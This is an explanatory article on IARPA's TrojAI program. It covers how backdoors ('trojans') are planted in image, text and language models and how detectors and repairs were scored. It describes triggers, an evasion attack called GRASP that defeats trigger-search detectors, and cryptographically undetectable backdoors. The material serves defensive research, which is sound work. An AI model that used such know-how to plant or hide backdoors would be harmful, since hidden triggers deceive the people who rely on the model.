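The draft seems to have planned a larger test from the start. Nextgov reported that detectors would have to scan roughly 1,000 models a day, which the final version listed only as a likely later requirement. Nextgov also described phases with rising accuracy standards, whereas the final plan kept the standard at halfway to perfection and made the problems harder. According to a January 2019 notice reprinted by Intelligence Community News, the tests would use "thousands of real AIs", a number the final plan could reach only over several stages.

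### Keeping adversarial examples out of the results

A detector that searches for small changes that fool a model will also find adversarial examples, which exist in clean models too. Researchers had already made printed patches that fool an untampered model from many angles. For example, the *Neural Cleanse* method correctly flagged the trojaned class in one face recognition model but also flagged 23 others. Wang and colleagues considered this acceptable because those classes were easier to attack and a user would want to know. In TrojAI, though, a model with a natural weakness but no trojan counted as clean, so a detector that reported a trojan in it would lose points.

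The Army Research Office accepted that this would happen and tried to make it less common. Where possible, the test team would train the models with the latest techniques for preventing adversarial examples, some of which had made them rarer, though none had eliminated them. The triggers also had to meet a set of conditions that few natural weaknesses would meet in full. They had to have a minimum size, work from different angles and in different light, and, in the first stage, make the model give the same wrong answer for every class.

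The Army Research Office also hoped that research would find a reliable difference between trojans and natural errors. Both are errors in a model's decision boundary, the line between inputs it puts in different classes. *Neural Cleanse* had worked because a trojan needed a smaller, more precise change than natural errors did, and perhaps the shape of the boundary would reveal trojans more generally.

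These measures made the scores easier to interpret, but they may also have made the test easier than detection in practice. Many developers do not train their models to resist adversarial examples, so a detector that did well in the program could raise more false alarms on ordinary models.

### One team, working in public

IARPA planned for all the award winners to work as a single team instead of competing, and to move to the next stage together. An applicant could propose work that detected nothing itself, as long as it clearly helped others on the team build better detectors. Besides deep learning specialists, the Army Research Office expected bids from people working on cybersecurity, data mining, model inversion and ways of explaining a model's decisions.

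Performers had no fixed delivery dates and could submit a new detector as often as once a week. The whole team would immediately see its score and running time. They would hold a weekly conference call, meet for a workshop about every six months, and talk in a shared Slack workspace. IARPA intended to publish records of those discussions after the program ended. It also wanted the detectors' source code in a public repository such as GitHub, with good documentation and a license that let anyone use it.

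The budget for all awards combined would support 8 to 10 lead researchers (professors or their industry counterparts) at 20% of their time, and 16 to 20 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers a year. The lead researchers' time adds up to no more than two full-time people, so students and postdocs would do most of the work.

The two-year plan had a base year and an optional second year, with funding for the second year dependent on satisfactory performance and available money. According to FedScoop, the draft announcement also mentioned possible follow-on work after the second year, but the timeline in the final announcement ended at two years.

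## How well did the 2019 goals and assumptions hold up?

When work began in 2020, *Neural Cleanse*, the detector closest to the program's goal, missed most trojans in a simple test. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, presented open-source software that members of the test team had written to produce trojaned models in bulk. They used it to train many trojaned classifiers for handwritten digits and then ran *Neural Cleanse* on them. It had caught all six trojaned models in its own paper, but it found an anomaly in only about 18% of these classifiers.

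Karra and colleagues also warned that nobody knew whether a detector that worked on one kind of trigger, planted in one way, would work on another. This question remained throughout the program.

### Scores against the target

The first round, in June 2020, matched the plan. Performers got 1,000 models to learn from, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested their detectors on another 100. NIST held back a further 100 to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the test set.

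The target was a log score of about 0.347, half the score from guessing. Reese and colleagues give results for three groups that looked for trojans by trying to reconstruct the trigger. The table lists the log score first (lower is better), then the ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one.

| Round | Purdue University | SRI International | Indiana University |
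|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020, images | 0.30 (0.91) | not listed | not listed |
| August 2020, images | 0.34 (0.91) | 0.47 (0.88) | 6.19 (0.71) |
| December 2020, images | 0.32 (0.92) | 0.37 (0.91) | 1.54 (0.65) |
| February 2021, images | 0.32 (0.90) | 0.34 (0.93) | 1.35 (0.61) |
| March 2021, text | 0.33 (0.94) | not listed | 0.31 (0.95) |
| April 2021, text | 0.26 (0.94) | not listed | 0.79 (0.79) |

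Purdue met the target in all nine rounds up to January 2022. Over the whole program, at least one of the three groups met it in 15 of the 17 rounds for which these scores exist. The exceptions were an image round in September 2022 (0.48) and a February 2024 round on models that spot malicious network traffic (0.65). Other kinds of detector may have done better on the September 2022 images. The scores are undated, so they don't show whether each new round began only after someone had beaten the previous one, as the 2019 plan required.

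Most passing scores only just beat the target. A detector that gave the right answer a 74% probability every time would score 0.30.

The detectors also tended to be specialized. NIST tested each detector from three of the image rounds on the models from the other two. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on the December models and poorly on the rest. The team that included Purdue did better, and its February 2021 detectors worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. But all three rounds involved the same task, and Reese and colleagues write that moving to a new kind of AI took each team significant work.

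### Why the program changed its main score

Indiana's August 2020 result shows the flaw in the log score. The detector ranked trojaned models above clean ones 71% of the time, clearly better than chance, but its log score was about nine times worse than guessing because the detector was sometimes very confident and wrong.

According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors often gave probabilities on the correct side of 50%, but those probabilities were poorly calibrated. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting them, and soon learned to clip them so that they never came too close to 0 or 1. This improved the log score without making the detectors any better at telling trojaned models from clean ones. The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure, though it kept reporting the log score.

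The change made it easier to compare research methods, but it dropped part of what the Army Research Office had asked for. ROC-AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models. Someone who has bought a single model has nothing to rank it against, and needs either a trustworthy probability that it contains a trojan or a score threshold above which to reject it.

### From two years to a wider program

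In 2022 IARPA extended TrojAI into a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and added a new goal, removing trojans.

Some of the expansion followed the 2019 plan. TrojAI added text in March 2021. The announcement had also suggested models that answer questions or play games, which led to rounds on question answering and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In one reinforcement learning round, the model had to cross a grid while avoiding squares of lava. The trigger was a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares, and a trojaned model that saw it would walk into the lava. The cybersecurity rounds, which included models that detect malware in PDF files and Android apps, were not part of the 2019 plan. TrojAI never tested audio, which the announcement had listed as a possible fifth stage, and Reese and colleagues name it among the gaps.

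The triggers also became more varied, as planned. A model could have up to four, and some worked only in a particular color or position. Others were filters that tinted the whole picture, which defeated detectors that searched for a small patch. A trigger could also make a model that locates objects in a scene miss one of them. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a model finds every zebra in a picture except the one with a patch on it.

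IARPA had planned for all the performers to work as one team, but the four main teams, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton Labs and SRI International, competed on a leaderboard. NIST's *The Challenge to Detect Stealthy Attacks Against AI Data* (2023) calls it a competition that anyone could enter. The original plan had some merit, because when the test team combined detectors from different teams, they did better than a combination of one team's detectors, although the gain was less reliable on the models NIST had held back.

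### The missing test of rare trojans

The planned stages with 2% trojaned models and 1,000 test models did not take place in that form, since no round had more than 504 test models. About half of the 19,264 models the test team built for the rounds had trojans, and the split was close to even in each round for which Reese and colleagues report it. A smaller round could have had rare trojans, but nothing in their account suggests this.

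False alarms are a much bigger problem when trojans are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half the models have trojans, nine out of ten warnings are correct. If 20 models in 1,000 have them, the detector catches 18 and flags 98 clean models, so fewer than one warning in six is correct. Its ROC-AUC would be the same in both cases.

The program also made the rounds harder by giving performers fewer examples, as the announcement had proposed. Some later rounds supplied only one clean model and one trojaned model.

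### Removing trojans

The announcement had asked only for detection. Reese and colleagues explain that a large model is often too valuable to throw away because it might contain a trojan. For this new task the test team created a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model keeps 90% of its accuracy, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Fidelity has to account for accuracy because ruining the model is an easy way to disable a trojan.

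SRI scored at least 0.94 on image classifiers with a method that compares the model's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures and corrects that activity where necessary. Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry in the October 2024 round scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time after the repair. Another entry reduced that rate to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, the same as guessing.

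Kristopher Reese, the program manager, told SIGNAL Media that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original, was a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers. In the final report, Reese and colleagues are more cautious, calling complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

### Trojans and natural weaknesses

The test team took the precautions planned in 2019 to keep adversarial examples out of the results. It also required the models to be highly accurate so that detectors would not flag ordinary errors as trojans. False positives were still a major problem throughout the program.

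Part of the reason is that clean models also develop trojan-like weaknesses. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, and an attacker who finds one can use it much like a planted trigger.

Purdue's Ex-Ray method is meant to distinguish natural trojans from planted ones. Suppose a detector has found a pattern that turns stop signs into speed limit signs. Ex-Ray compares the internal features that the model normally uses to distinguish those two signs with the features that the pattern changes. If they are largely the same, the pattern is probably natural, since it works by making a stop sign look more like a speed limit sign. A planted trigger tends to work through unrelated features. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%. Natural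 trojans were common where the test team had not trained the models to resist adversarial examples, as in the August 2020 round.

The final report is inconsistent about how far TrojAI solved this problem. In one passage, Reese and colleagues write that the program overcame it by using statistical techniques and probing models with test patches. Elsewhere they call false positives a persistent challenge and ask for new ways to separate natural weaknesses from malicious ones. The second account fits the rest of their evidence better. The 2019 rule that a naturally weak model counts as clean also looks less sensible now, since an attacker could exploit the weakness.

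### Whether the method of attack mattered

The way an attacker planted a trojan affected detection more than the Army Research Office had expected. Models trained from scratch start from random weights, so two clean ones can end up with very different weights. An attacker who fine-tunes a public model changes its weights only slightly, and a defender who has the original can examine the difference. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection significantly easier for methods that study the weights, while methods that reconstruct the trigger worked better on models trained from scratch.

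Smaller choices by the attacker also affected detection. In one experiment on language models, the test team trained simple classifiers to recognize from a model's internal activity when a trojan was active. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to give the malicious response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere after it.

Some performers also designed trojans to evade detection, which the announcement had told them not to do. Searching for a trigger usually works because a rough approximation of it has some effect on the model, and the search can use that effect to get closer. An attack called GRASP makes the model respond more narrowly to the exact trigger, which leaves the search with less guidance. Its inventors report that it defeats this kind of detector. Good scores on the program's standard trojans are therefore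 weak evidence that a detector would work against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Judging a model by inspection alone

The program's central assumption was that a finished model contains enough evidence to reveal a trojan. Two main ways of finding that evidence emerged.

Weight analysis looks for traces of the trojan in the model's weights, without running the model. A typical detector summarizes each layer with statistics such as the average, the extremes and the overall size of the weights, and learns from labeled examples which combinations indicate a trojan. For example, if a trigger makes the model classify every sign as a speed limit sign, the "speed limit" category has to cover a much wider range of pictures than the others, and the final weights leading to it tend to be unusually large. Weight analysis is fast and did very well on small models, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 for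 PDF malware detectors, but scored only 0.75 on models that locate objects. Reese and colleagues found that it generally gets worse as models grow, because a small change is harder to detect in a large network. Weight analysis also doesn't produce a trigger that a person could check.

Trigger inversion works backward from the model's behavior to a trigger that would cause it, as *Neural Cleanse* does. Much of the progress was in speed. Purdue's K-Arm method scans each category briefly, then focuses the search on those where the trigger is shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with older methods. For models that locate objects, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model when the limit was ten minutes, and a later Purdue method finished in a few hundred seconds. Text was difficult because a search can't move gradually from one word to another, so Purdue searched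 over weighted mixtures of all the words in the vocabulary and then checked which words dominated. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, but it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

These results support the assumption for small and medium-sized models, with one large qualification. Many of the detectors were trained on labeled models that the test team had made in the same way as the test models, and a buyer would have no such models. Reese and colleagues write that most performers adapted their methods to work with few or no trojaned examples, and they describe this kind of detection as under-explored.

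### Language models

Nominally, the program's best result came from large language models. In the April 2024 round, four teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0, but on only 12 test models.

Purdue's winning method searched for the malicious response instead of the trigger. The attackers had trained each trojaned model to produce a fixed piece of text, so the model tended to complete that text when given its first word, even after an ordinary prompt. The detector tried every word in the vocabulary as a starting point and looked for a continuation to which the model assigned suspiciously high probability. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that these trojans were easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given "mercury" would always complete the phrase. The test team later built subtler trojans, including one that made a model answer a question correctly and then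 advertise an invented product related to the question.

The April round had also accepted only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. When the test team tried the four perfect detectors on 12 other models with less reliable trojans, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Less reliable trojans had made little difference in an earlier question-answering round, where the typical drop in ROC-AUC was under 0.05. Twelve models are too few to measure the decline precisely, but it matters because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

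Detection may also have a theoretical limit. Reese and colleagues say that detection with little data is especially hard for "cryptographically secure trojans", which are designed to be as hard to find as a code is to break. They cite *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors, as evidence that removing trojans could be practical even where perfect detection is not. If such trojans are feasible in the models people use, better inspection alone will not solve the problem.

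### How the program's managers judged it

Reese told SIGNAL Media that TrojAI had made a "massive scientific impact". The teams had produced just over 150 publications, and other researchers were using the program's data. Reese cited the Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of TrojAI but had used the data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement learning models. By February 2025, NIST had publicly released more than 14,000 models. In 2024, Reese had told IARPA that the work was proving trojans were "not an unsolvable problem".

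The final report gives more support to the claim about research than to the optimism about the problem. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" and write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete. The largest models they tested had 9 billion parameters. They also write that they involved outside researchers less than they had hoped.

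They say that other DARPA and IARPA programs are looking to continue the work, but do not name them. Their own proposals include research on reasoning models, on AI agents, which can take actions on their own, and on methods that could prove a trojan is gone. They also want organizations to have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. Reese had suggested a similar idea to SIGNAL Media: an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, named after the company that tests electrical products for safety. The government could then have a model checked before buying it.
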